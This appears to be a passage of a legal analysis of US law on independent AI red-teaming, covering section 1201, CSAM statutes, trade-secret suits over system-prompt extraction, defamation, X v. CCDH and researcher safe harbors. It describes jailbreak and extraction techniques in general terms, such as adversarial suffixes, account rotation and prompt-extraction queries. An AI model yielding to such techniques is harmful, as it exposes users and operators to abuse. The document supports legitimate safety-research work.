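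Rate limits were an easier question. The statute describes a lock that opens when someone supplies something, while a rate limit requires users to stop sending requests for a while. OpenAI's documentation explains how to write a program that waits longer after each error, so a tester who does this is following the company's advice. Rotating IP addresses looks more like evasion. The Register relied on a 2016 case in which a coupon website blocked all traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The court held that the block was not an effective control because people could still reach the site through other providers.

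The Register divided guardrails into external filters, system prompts and alignment training. None requires the user to enter a password or anything similar. They let through a nearly infinite variety of prompts, and users do not need the company's approval for each one. The recommendation cites a study in which OpenAI's filters failed to stop 60 percent of phishing-related content even without an attack. The jailbreak method in the record that came closest to ordinary circumvention was adding a string of random-looking text to a forbidden request. The Register thought that even this may not bypass alignment training any more than a cleverly worded question does.

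The weaker part of this reasoning is that a system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, since a login also processes a stolen password like a legitimate one. Most courts accept the argument in both cases, but a judge who agreed with *Actuate* might not. The DVD groups had offered a stronger argument, that getting past a safety guardrail gives the user no more access to a copyrighted work than before. Getting a chatbot to write an insult it had refused to write, for example, does not open a file. Perlmutter agreed that the evidence on which "works" testers reach was thin, and noted that it is unclear whether copyright protects AI models or whether chatbot users ever access them. But she did not rule on the point in the recommendation.

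NTIA agreed with the Register about new accounts, rate limits and IP rotation, but disagreed about jailbreak prompts that make a chatbot reveal its system prompt. If a model has been trained not to disclose those instructions, NTIA considered getting around that training to be circumvention. This is the strongest case for applying section 1201 to a prompt, because a long system prompt written by a company's employees could well be a copyrighted work, and users cannot normally see it. But users have no approved way to unlock the text, so it is hard to identify what "information" or "process" they would need to apply. The Register thought that even this kind of prompting was unlikely to violate the law.

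### Why the Office refused anyway

The Register found the research valuable and "likely noninfringing." Testers copy little or nothing from the software, the code they interact with is mainly functional, and a paper on a chatbot's biases does not compete with the chatbot. If a company made out an infringement claim, all four factors courts use to assess fair use would favor the researchers.

The petition failed because the Register concluded that the obstacles to the research came from companies' control of their own services, not from section 1201. An exemption can help only if section 1201 is what stops the research. A company can close an account, limit purchases, change a model in the middle of a study or withhold technical details whether or not section 1201 exists. The supporters' own evidence was consistent with this conclusion. The academics had written that the risk of losing an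 account "by itself" might deter researchers, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that legal protection would not prevent suspensions.

The Register also could not find a project that section 1201 had stopped. The supporters cited a study called *Masterkey*, which left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main tests partly because its owner, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. But the researchers never said they would have evaded the suspensions if the law had allowed it, and they reported no trouble testing jailbreaks on GPT-4, Bing Chat and Google's Bard. The artist whom Midjourney banned had opened more accounts and finished the project, and there was no sign that Midjourney had threatened a section 1201 claim.

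This standard is hard to meet for research that people never start. Anyone who described a specific plan to break a lock would also reveal it to the company they meant to test. Perlmutter did not require lawsuits or threatening letters, but she treated the lack of any concrete example as significant because a legal claim over these techniques looked so weak. That is a fair reading of the statute, under which the test is whether the ban has an effect, not whether researchers worry about one.

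According to the recommendation, exempting jailbreak prompts for trustworthiness research might also have backfired by leading people to infer that the same prompts were illegal for everyone else. A novelist or a curious teenager who used such a prompt to get past a chatbot's refusal would then seem to need an exemption too.

The Register also had practical doubts about NTIA's version. Earlier exemptions generally applied to works and devices that people had obtained lawfully, while this one would have applied to other companies' servers. Running a large model costs money, and the Register would have had to consider whether heavy unauthorized testing might make companies less able to offer free or cheap services.

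NTIA had asked Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, to interpret the existing exemption for security research as covering some trustworthiness research if the proposed exemption failed. It argued that a tendency to produce biased or infringing output might itself be a security flaw. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand the existing exemption and partly because it required a lawfully acquired device or permission, which would still have excluded most of the research.

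Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, told reporters that the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201," according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that Wilson also said NTIA tends to look at policy while the Office looks at its legal authority. This difference explains only part of the disagreement, because NTIA was also interpreting the statute when it took its position on system prompts.

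### Was the denial a partial win?

Supporters of the petition presented the result as good news. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy stressed that the Office, at the Hacking Policy Council's urging, had clarified that common research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* was more reserved. It said the ruling lowered legal risk but did not give researchers the full protection they had asked for. Both organizations had campaigned for the exemption, so they had reason to show that the effort achieved something.

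Their claim is mostly right about section 1201. An exemption would have protected only people who met its conditions, and would have expired after three years unless renewed. The Register's reasoning applies to anyone who uses these techniques, for any purpose, and does not expire. A tester's lawyer can also cite the Register's several pages of analysis if a company threatens to sue.

But the recommendation does not bind a court. Congress gave the Librarian power to grant exemptions, and the Librarian granted none here, so testers have no rule to rely on. The analysis of what counts as circumvention explains why the Office did not act. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have had to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, even when an agency has offered a reasonable reading. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), they can still give an agency's view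 weight according to how thorough and persuasive it is.

The Register's analysis of new accounts should carry weight under that approach, because it collects decisions from several courts and NTIA independently reached the same conclusion. The analysis of jailbreak prompts has less support, because it cites research papers instead of rulings on similar conduct, NTIA disagreed with part of it, and Perlmutter repeatedly limited the findings to "the record." A company with better evidence of how its filters work could ask a judge to reach a different conclusion.

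The decision did much less to help testers do more research, because it left account bans and contract terms unchanged.

### What remains risky

Breaking encryption is the clearest remaining legal risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks decrypting software for AI research unrelated to security is probably still illegal. Suppose a researcher buys a talking toy with an encrypted AI model inside. Asking the toy questions, even thousands of them, doesn't bypass a digital lock, but decrypting its software to read the hidden instructions or copy the model to a faster computer probably does. Because the researcher owns the toy, the security exemption may apply to a search for ways strangers could listen in, but it may not cover a test of whether the toy talks to girls differently from boys. An exemption for trustworthiness research would help here, but its supporters in 2024 offered no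 examples of this kind.

Models that anyone can download and run are much safer to study, because there is usually no lock to break. Their licenses still apply.

Tests of consumer apps raise a different problem because websites increasingly use software to block bots. In December 2025, Google sued SerpApi, a company that automatically collects Google search results and sells them. According to the complaint, Google's SearchGuard system sends a challenge to a visitor's browser and withholds the results until it gets an acceptable response. Google alleges that SerpApi passes the challenge by imitating ordinary browsers, and that this violates section 1201 because the results include copyrighted images and other material. SerpApi says it collects only what anyone can see without signing in. Reddit had sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in October 2025, alleging that the companies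 collecting the data had bypassed Google's controls to reach Reddit posts in the search results.

The system described in these allegations is closer to a lock than anything in the 2024 record. A rate limit makes a user wait, while SearchGuard withholds the page until it receives a response. Consumer chatbots may use similar checks. Researchers who type their prompts by hand or pay for API access don't need to defeat these checks, but a researcher might have to if they use a script that poses as a human visitor to collect thousands of answers from the app. That conduct would be much harder to defend with the Register's reasoning about IP addresses.

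The company would still have to identify the copyrighted work its bot check protects. A chatbot's answer usually isn't copyrighted, because the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. The app's software might qualify. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit held that a game company's bot-detection software controlled access to the live experience of playing the game online, even though players already had the game's code on their computers. An AI company could try to extend that reasoning to its app, but a chatbot conversation contains much less human-authored material than a game world does.

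In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages of a website not to visit. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, since it makes a request rather than putting up a barrier. OpenAI won by arguing for a narrow reading of the law, and a tester could quote that argument if OpenAI ever sued over a jailbreak prompt.

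Section 1201 separately bans distributing circumvention tools. *Amazon v. Perplexity* may protect toolmakers from some CFAA claims, but not from that ban. A university could be liable for publishing software whose main purpose is to defeat a bot check, even if its own researchers never run it, but it faces little risk in publishing a program that sends paired prompts through an API.

### The exemptions for 2027 to 2030

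The U.S. Copyright Office opened its tenth round on June 9, 2026, with the notice *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026). Petitions were due on August 24. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists the exemptions open for renewal, including the one for good-faith security research. It omits AI trustworthiness research because the Librarian never granted that exemption, so anyone who wants it has to file a new petition and prove the case from the beginning.

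On October 28, the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups that exemption and the petitions for new or expanded ones into ten classes. Security researchers can therefore expect to keep their current protection, with its current limits, until October 2030.

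It is less clear whether an exemption for AI research is being considered again. In *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investor newsletter's account of the notice, Gayed (2026) counts 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and names six of the ten classes. Those six cover captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, repair and two kinds of video game use. None concerns AI testing, but Gayed does not identify the other four, so AI research could be among them. In the notice, the Office did write that researchers covered by an exemption for academic text and data mining may bypass locks to compile training data for AI models. That helps nonprofit researchers who want to build or study a dataset, but it does not cover probing a company's chatbot.

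If one of the remaining classes covers AI research, its supporters must submit their full legal argument and evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. In the last round, supporters supplied much of the detail about how researchers get past guardrails only in their replies, where the June notice bars new issues and evidence. Supporters would also need what the 2024 petition lacked, such as a named project that someone gave up because of section 1201, or a lock that a bias researcher cannot lawfully bypass on a device they own. If AI research is not among the ten classes, the next regular chance to ask for an exemption will probably come in 2029.

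## Which tests and publications carry other legal risks?

Contract, anti-hacking and copyright law mostly concern how a tester gets an answer from a chatbot, but other laws concern what the answer contains or what the tester later publishes. The strictest cover child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A tester who generates such images to show that a model will produce them may commit a serious crime, even with the AI company's permission.

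### Child sexual abuse material

Two federal statutes matter most. Section 2252A of the federal criminal code covers child pornography, which Congress defined to include computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real minor, and images altered so that an identifiable child appears in a sexual scene. Section 1466A covers obscene images of minors, even drawings of children who don't exist. (Roughly, obscene material appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive and lacks serious value.)

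| What the model produces | Main federal law | Is "no real child" a defense? |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic image of an invented child** | Section 2252A, and section 1466A if obscene | Under 2252A, but not under 1466A |
| **Real child's likeness placed in a sexual scene** | Section 2252A | No |
| **Obscene drawing or cartoon of a child** | Section 1466A | No |
| **Sexual story about a child** | General obscenity laws | No, but the two statutes above cover only images |

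Possession carries up to 10 years in prison under either statute, and up to 20 if the image shows a child under 12. Distributing or receiving the images carries five to 20 years, as does producing them under section 1466A.

Neither statute has an exception for research or journalism, and the defenses are poorly suited to testing. One defense, which applies only to possession, protects a person who had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, and let nobody else see them. That helps someone who gets an illegal image by accident, but not someone measuring an attack success rate, which takes hundreds of attempts. Some image generators return four pictures for each prompt, so even one prompt could exceed the limit.

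The defense that no real child was involved could also fail because of the model's training data. Many of the models people use to make CSAM were trained partly on images of real abuse, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. A prosecutor could argue that such a model's output depends on real children, and an outsider usually can't find out what the training data contained.

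A tester may be at legal risk even if the model refuses, because both statutes punish attempts and a prosecutor could treat the prompt itself as one. When users try to generate this material, AI companies also report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. No good-faith AI tester appears to have faced federal charges over such a test, but the Justice Department's 2022 promise not to charge good-faith security researchers covers only the CFAA.

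The Constitution sets some limits on these prosecutions. Riana Pfefferkorn (2024) describes these limits as a significant challenge for law enforcement in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on virtual child pornography because it covered images that were neither obscene nor made by abusing a child. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against Steven Anderegg for possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal. The ruling rests on the privacy of the home, so it would offer little protection to a researcher who generates images on a company's servers and stores them on a university's.

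State laws add to the risk. California extended its child pornography laws to AI-generated images in January 2025, and in September 2025 Texas created an offense for obscene images that appear to show a child, including cartoons and AI output. California's penal code offers a defense for acts that aid "legitimate scientific or educational purposes," so a researcher there might have a defense in state court but not in federal court for the same test.

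Pfefferkorn has urged Congress to create a safe harbor for testing models for CSAM, and she renewed the call in a *New York Times* op-ed in January 2026, after Grok generated sexualized images of children. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that current laws do not "correctly distinguish" well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing. According to Newser, she compared the situation to security research before the Justice Department's 2022 policy.

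The proposal mainly covers companies that test their own models. A safe harbor limited to them would not protect reporters and nonprofit groups. A broader one would give people who want the images an excuse to make them, and a test that used a real child's face could harm that child whatever the tester's motive. A 2025 Senate bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, addressed the narrower task of screening training data for known abuse images. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection groups to test models for this material. Under that approach, the authorities vet testers in advance, so testers don't have to rely on arguing a defense after an arrest.

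Without such permission, organizations rely on indirect tests. They can check separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. A model that can do both can probably combine them, which is why the child-protection group Thorn advises developers to keep the two kinds of images apart in training data. These checks test what the model can do, but not whether the product's filters would stop the combination. A company can test those filters by sending them forbidden prompts without passing the prompts on to the image generator, but outsiders can't separate the filters from the generator.

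Researchers can also examine training data without looking at the images. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared images listed in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset, with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Child-protection organizations confirmed more than 1,000 matches. The method works only if the developer discloses its data, and it can't find images that nobody has catalogued.

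A third approach is to study what other users have already made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026) estimates that Grok produced three million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 depicting children. The group extrapolated from a sample of images that Grok had posted publicly on X, so its researchers did not have to prompt the model. Not all sexualized images are illegal, but saving a copy of an illegal one would still raise the problem of possession.

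Even companies' own figures are hard to interpret. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, warns in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* that a higher count of harmful outputs may only mean the company tested more or got better at detecting them.

### Sexual images of real adults

The law restricts testers much less when everyone in the images is an adult. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor.

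The act does not mention red-teaming. It punishes publishing and threatening to publish, so a tester who generates a fake nude and shows it to no one does not violate it. It also exempts disclosures made reasonably and in good faith to law enforcement or for a legitimate scientific or educational purpose. That wording could cover a researcher who sends a sample to the company's safety team, but probably not a newspaper that prints the image when a description would do.

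Some states go further. Texas punishes producing a sexually explicit deepfake without the person's consent, as well as distributing it. Testers can avoid most of this risk by using pictures of consenting adults. In early 2026, for example, Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to sexualize the images. They could still test whether Grok would refuse when told that the person in the picture had not agreed. Consent doesn't remove the risk for pictures of minors, because a child can't legally agree to appear in sexual material.

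### Extracting hidden instructions

A system prompt can be valuable to a competitor, and companies have begun to claim system prompts as trade secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because it is not generally known. The owner can sue someone who acquires it by "improper means," such as theft, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering, or working out how a product is made by studying it, is lawful.

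The best-known case is *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in federal court in Massachusetts on February 26, 2025. OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, alleged that Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie tried to make the chatbot reveal its full system prompt. In some messages, he added a request for the prompt to an ordinary medical question. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to gain access. OpenEvidence sued for trade-secret theft, breach of contract, and violations of the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and a Massachusetts law on unfair business practices.

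Pathway moved to dismiss the case that June. It argued that it had obtained nothing, that the prompt was still confidential, and that its conduct was ordinary benchmarking of a competitor, according to Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* reports that Pathway also called its questions lawful reverse engineering through a public interface.

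No judge ruled on these arguments. In October 2025, OpenEvidence dropped the suit after Doximity, which it was suing separately, bought Pathway. The dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could file again, and it planned to pursue the allegations in another suit (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)). A third suit, against Veracity Health, settled about a week later. That left the Doximity case, in which OpenEvidence alleges that senior executives posed as physicians to get access and then asked for its "secret code."

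OpenEvidence's decision to drop its trade-secret claim suggests that the trade-secret theory is weak. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection*, defendants argued that anyone could have asked the chatbot the same questions, and OpenEvidence responded with an amended complaint that left out its trade-secret and copyright claims. It kept its claim for breach of contract.

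Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that a judge might treat extraction prompts as a breach of an existing duty or as something closer to reverse engineering. Older cases support both views. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that reverse engineering was not improper merely because a software license forbade it. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a huge number of publicly available insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Testers who send thousands of extraction prompts could face a similar argument.

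An independent tester is in a better position than Pathway was, if the tester uses a genuine account and isn't building a competing product. But publication could make the damages much larger, because a secret loses its value once everyone can read it. The tester can reduce this risk by describing a troubling instruction without printing the whole prompt. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A prompt isn't a secret if the company has already published it, as Anthropic does with the main system prompts for its Claude apps.

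Paired tests carry almost none of this risk, because they use only answers that the company would show to any customer.

### Publishing the results

The First Amendment is a weak defense against a breach-of-contract claim, but it strongly protects publishing true findings on matters of public concern. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because the host had played no part in the recording. A newspaper that reports someone else's red-team results can rely on that rule, but the rule doesn't protect a tester from liability for obtaining the results illegally.

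A company that thinks a report is wrong can sue for defamation, but it has to prove that the report contains a false statement of fact that damaged its reputation. A large AI company would probably count as a public figure in a dispute over its product's safety, so it would also have to show that the tester knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. A tester who makes an honest mistake is therefore fairly safe, but one who ignores clear evidence of a grading error is not. Opinions are also safe unless they imply false facts. Saying that a chatbot is not good enough for teenagers is an opinion, but saying that it gave harmful answers to half of all teenagers is a factual claim that a test with invented users could not support.

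Omitting how a result was obtained can be as legally risky for a tester as publishing a wrong number. In 2023, X sued the watchdog group Media Matters in Texas over a report that showed major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X alleged that Media Matters had set up its account and refreshed the page until these rare pairings appeared, then presented them as typical. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2024. An AI company could make the same accusation about a jailbreak that took hundreds of tries. The tester's best protection would be to report the number of attempts.

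Defending even a weak lawsuit is expensive. Most states have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues. Under California's version, the person being sued must first show that the claim arises from speech or related activity on a public issue. The company that sued must then show that it will probably win. If it can't, the judge strikes the claim, and the company normally pays the other side's legal fees.

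This protection depends on where the company sues, because there is no federal anti-SLAPP statute. Federal courts in California apply much of the state's law, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas has refused to apply the Texas version in federal cases. Companies can also sue abroad. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked X from suing Media Matters in Ireland, ruling that Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). A 2010 US statute bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards, but it does not cover the cost of defending a suit abroad.

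### X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The lawsuit most relevant to independent testers is X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), filed in July 2023 over reports that hate speech was flourishing on the social media platform. X claimed that CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping posts, or collecting them with software. X also brought a CFAA claim and accused CCDH of interfering with its contracts and inducing others to break theirs, according to Axios' *X's lawsuit against hate speech watchdog group tossed by judge* (2024). X blamed the research for the loss of millions of dollars in advertising.

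Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 under California's anti-SLAPP law, concluding that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X's lawyer had argued that the case was about users' privacy, but Breyer found that the complaint focused far more on what CCDH had published than on how it collected data. He refused to let X file a revised complaint (Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*).

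Breyer's reasoning about damages matters most for testers. X sought compensation for the effects of the reports through a contract claim rather than a defamation claim, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false. Breyer wrote that X "wishes to have it both ways," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024). He also found that the scraping had not harmed the platform itself, so any money X spent in response was meant to repair its image.

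If other judges follow Breyer's decision, an AI company could not use its ban on safety testing to recover sales lost to an accurate report. The company could still bring a narrower suit for an injunction or its computing costs and leave the published findings out of its complaint. The decision would then help a tester much less.

X appealed. In a brief opposing the appeal, the Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil liberties groups argued that enforcing terms of service to shut down public-interest research would violate public policy. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on September 30, 2026, and has not ruled, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one judge questioned X's theory of contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable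 for publishing true information. Judges' questions do not reliably predict their votes. A written ruling on either point would bind federal trial courts in California.

### Government pressure on researchers

The government has also pressured researchers, and some have gone to court over it. In 2023, a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked, on the theory that its disinformation research amounted to censorship. The Observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down under pressure from that inquiry and private lawsuits.

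The Trump administration then turned to immigration law. On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring Americans. Examples in an internal memorandum included threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms. In a December cable, the State Department told officers screening H-1B work visa applicants to look for experience in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety. The cable was not specifically about AI, but the trust and safety field includes people who test chatbots for harmful output.

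On December 19, two weeks after the European Commission fined X about $140 million, Rubio determined that CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, could be deported. Ahmed is a British citizen and a permanent US resident whose wife and child are American. Four days later, Rubio announced action against Ahmed and four Europeans, accusing them of organized efforts to "coerce American platforms" into suppressing viewpoints they opposed. The government cited CCDH's reports on hate and disinformation and its campaigns to influence advertisers, but not its tests of chatbots.

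Rubio used a provision that allows deportation when a person's presence or activities could have serious foreign policy consequences. It generally protects lawful beliefs and statements, unless the secretary of state personally finds that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. Ahmed sued on December 24, arguing that the government was punishing protected speech and denying due process. The next day, a judge barred the government from detaining him (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Feds From Detaining Hate Speech Researcher*).

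The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose roughly 500 members include CCDH, challenged the whole policy in March 2026. It submitted evidence that noncitizen members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or planned to leave the country. The coalition had suspended its in-person events in the United States. These accounts came from the people suing, but the judge accepted them at this early stage. They are also more specific than most evidence that legal threats deter research.

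Chief Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy on July 14 in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it burdened people who wanted more content moderation but not those who wanted less. The government said the policy reached only people who helped foreign governments censor speech. Boasberg accepted that stopping foreign officials from suppressing Americans' speech was a legitimate goal. But when he asked how the private researchers on Rubio's list fit the government's description, its lawyer could not connect them to any foreign government's power.

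The order did not decide whether the government could deport any particular person, and on September 8, Judge Loretta Preska in New York dismissed Ahmed's own case. According to Singh and Raymond (2026), in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, she wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction. That ruling was probably a July decision that the Palestinian activist Mohsen Mahdawi should have challenged his detention in immigration court.

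Preska kept the ban on detaining Ahmed in place for five business days so he could appeal, and CCDH asked her to extend it. Ahmed responded that transparency and accountability "are not censorship" and that the group would continue its work. In the coalition's case, Boasberg has partly granted a request to clarify his order and asked for further arguments, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

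## What protections exist, and what has been proposed?

AI companies decide whether to close a tester's account, enforce their terms or bring a civil claim, so they can remove much of a tester's risk by promising not to. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked companies for a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue people over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, but Stanford HAI reported in February 2025 that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection. Companies have since made narrower promises and invited a few organizations in to test their systems. Neither Congress nor any state appears to have passed a law specifically to protect independent AI testers.

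### The two promises

Both promises would cover research into any behavior of an AI system, including output that the usage policy forbids, so they would apply to bias tests as well as searches for security flaws. Each side would also have duties.

| | The company would | The tester would |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal claims** | Bring no suit, treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, and waive conflicting terms | Test only the systems the policy covers, without disrupting them or harming users |
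| **Accounts** | Make reasonable efforts not to penalize research, offer an appeal, and restore accounts it wrongly restricted | Follow the company's published rules for research |
| **Other people's data** | Set rules for handling it | Stop testing on finding any, report it at once and delete all copies |
| **Publication** | Not limit research because the results might hurt its interests | Report flaws promptly and hold back details for an agreed period, usually 90 days |

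The company would also make it known that a tester had acted in good faith if somebody else sued.

Calling the research "authorized" helps protect researchers from criminal charges as well as lawsuits, because a prosecutor would have trouble building a CFAA case on access that the company had publicly allowed. But permission is irrelevant to some crimes, such as producing child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their legal safe harbor covers only civil liability. They recommend that governments separately protect responsible testing for illegal content, by statute or through a policy like the Justice Department's 2022 one on security research.

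The technical safe harbor is harder to design because the company has to distinguish researchers from everyone else. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this.

Outside organizations, such as universities and nonprofits, could approve researchers in advance. Each organization would have its own API keys (codes that identify who is sending requests) and would be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta has used the University of Michigan as a similar intermediary for academics who study its social media data. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers computing power and data, could help choose the first partners. This method suits large automated studies, but API keys do not give access to the consumer app, which has the chatbot's teen settings and parental alerts.

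The other option is a review after the company's systems flag an account. Researchers would register a project beforehand, listing their names, affiliations, timeline and the forbidden topics they planned to test. The company would check whether the account belonged to a recognized institution, whether the violations matched the registered plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. If the company still suspended a researcher, they could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a set time, such as 30 days. Although that is fast for an appeal, the wait could disrupt a study because the chatbot may change in the meantime.

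### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne, the flaw-reporting company, turned much of the legal half of this proposal into standard wording. On January 20, 2026, it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work (HackerOne, 2026). The exemptions might help a tester contest a ban, but the announcement includes no promise to keep anyone's account open.

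The framework covers more than security. Under HackerOne's instructions, it applies to "probing model behavior, unintended outputs, safety bypasses, or robustness issues," which includes most jailbreak testing. The instructions don't mention bias, but a biased answer would usually count as an unintended output. In MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, industry analyst Rob Enderle said that a vulnerability in an AI system "could be an unintended bias." A company might dispute that a biased answer was unintended if it had meant to produce the difference in treatment.

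Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't change which products a company's program includes. If the program lists the company's API but leaves out its app for teenagers, the safe harbor doesn't cover people who test the app.

Two of HackerOne's rules address weaknesses in older company policies. The company may not decide by itself whether a tester acted in good faith, and it may not withdraw the protection retroactively. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved the decision about good faith for themselves.

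It is unclear who has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. Adopters get a badge on their HackerOne page, but neither the launch announcement nor the instructions name any. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but not as an adopter. As a rough comparison, pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found HackerOne's older safe harbor, for security research, on 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account, or 29 percent, though pwnkit did not publish the underlying data. Adoption of the AI version is probably lower, because new programs get the older safe harbor automatically but have to opt in to the AI one.

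A company's promise not to sue testers binds only that company, and only for systems it owns or controls. A bank whose customer-service chatbot is built on another developer's model can agree not to sue a tester who probes it for racial bias, but the bank can't waive the developer's terms or consent on behalf of a customer whose data the chatbot reveals. The promise doesn't bind prosecutors either, although the bank's authorization would be useful evidence for the defense.

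Companies can still reduce researchers' legal risk from third parties. Under its bug bounty terms, GitHub shares substantive details of a report with an affected third party only after that party commits not to take legal action against the researcher. It reveals the researcher's identity only with the researcher's written permission.

### What bug bounties accept

A tester who has found a fault also needs somewhere to report it. Software companies have long run bug bounties, but they generally define a bug as a security flaw. The safe harbor policy that IBM (2025) adopted protects people who look for "a security flaw or vulnerability," in almost the same words as the Justice Department's policy. Adobe expanded its bounty to cover its new AI features, but that expansion was also for security research.

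OpenAI went further on March 25, 2026, when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but aren't security vulnerabilities. The eligible problems are still mostly technical. They include attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its controls on bots and banned accounts. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine.

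Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI could take a specific step to fix them. A flaw that lets a chatbot write a starvation diet for a 13-year-old arguably meets the first condition. Bias findings fit these conditions less well, because the harm is usually spread over thousands of decisions and the remedy may be to retrain the model.

| Program | Harmful output | Bias |
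|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty** | Excludes jailbreaks; may accept other flaws that lead directly to harm | Not listed; case by case at most |
| **Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty** | Focuses on universal jailbreaks | Outside its focus |
| **Google's AI bounty, as launched in October 2025** | Sends content problems to the feedback tools in its products | Same |
| **IBM safe harbor policy** | Only if it involves a security flaw | Only if it involves a security flaw |

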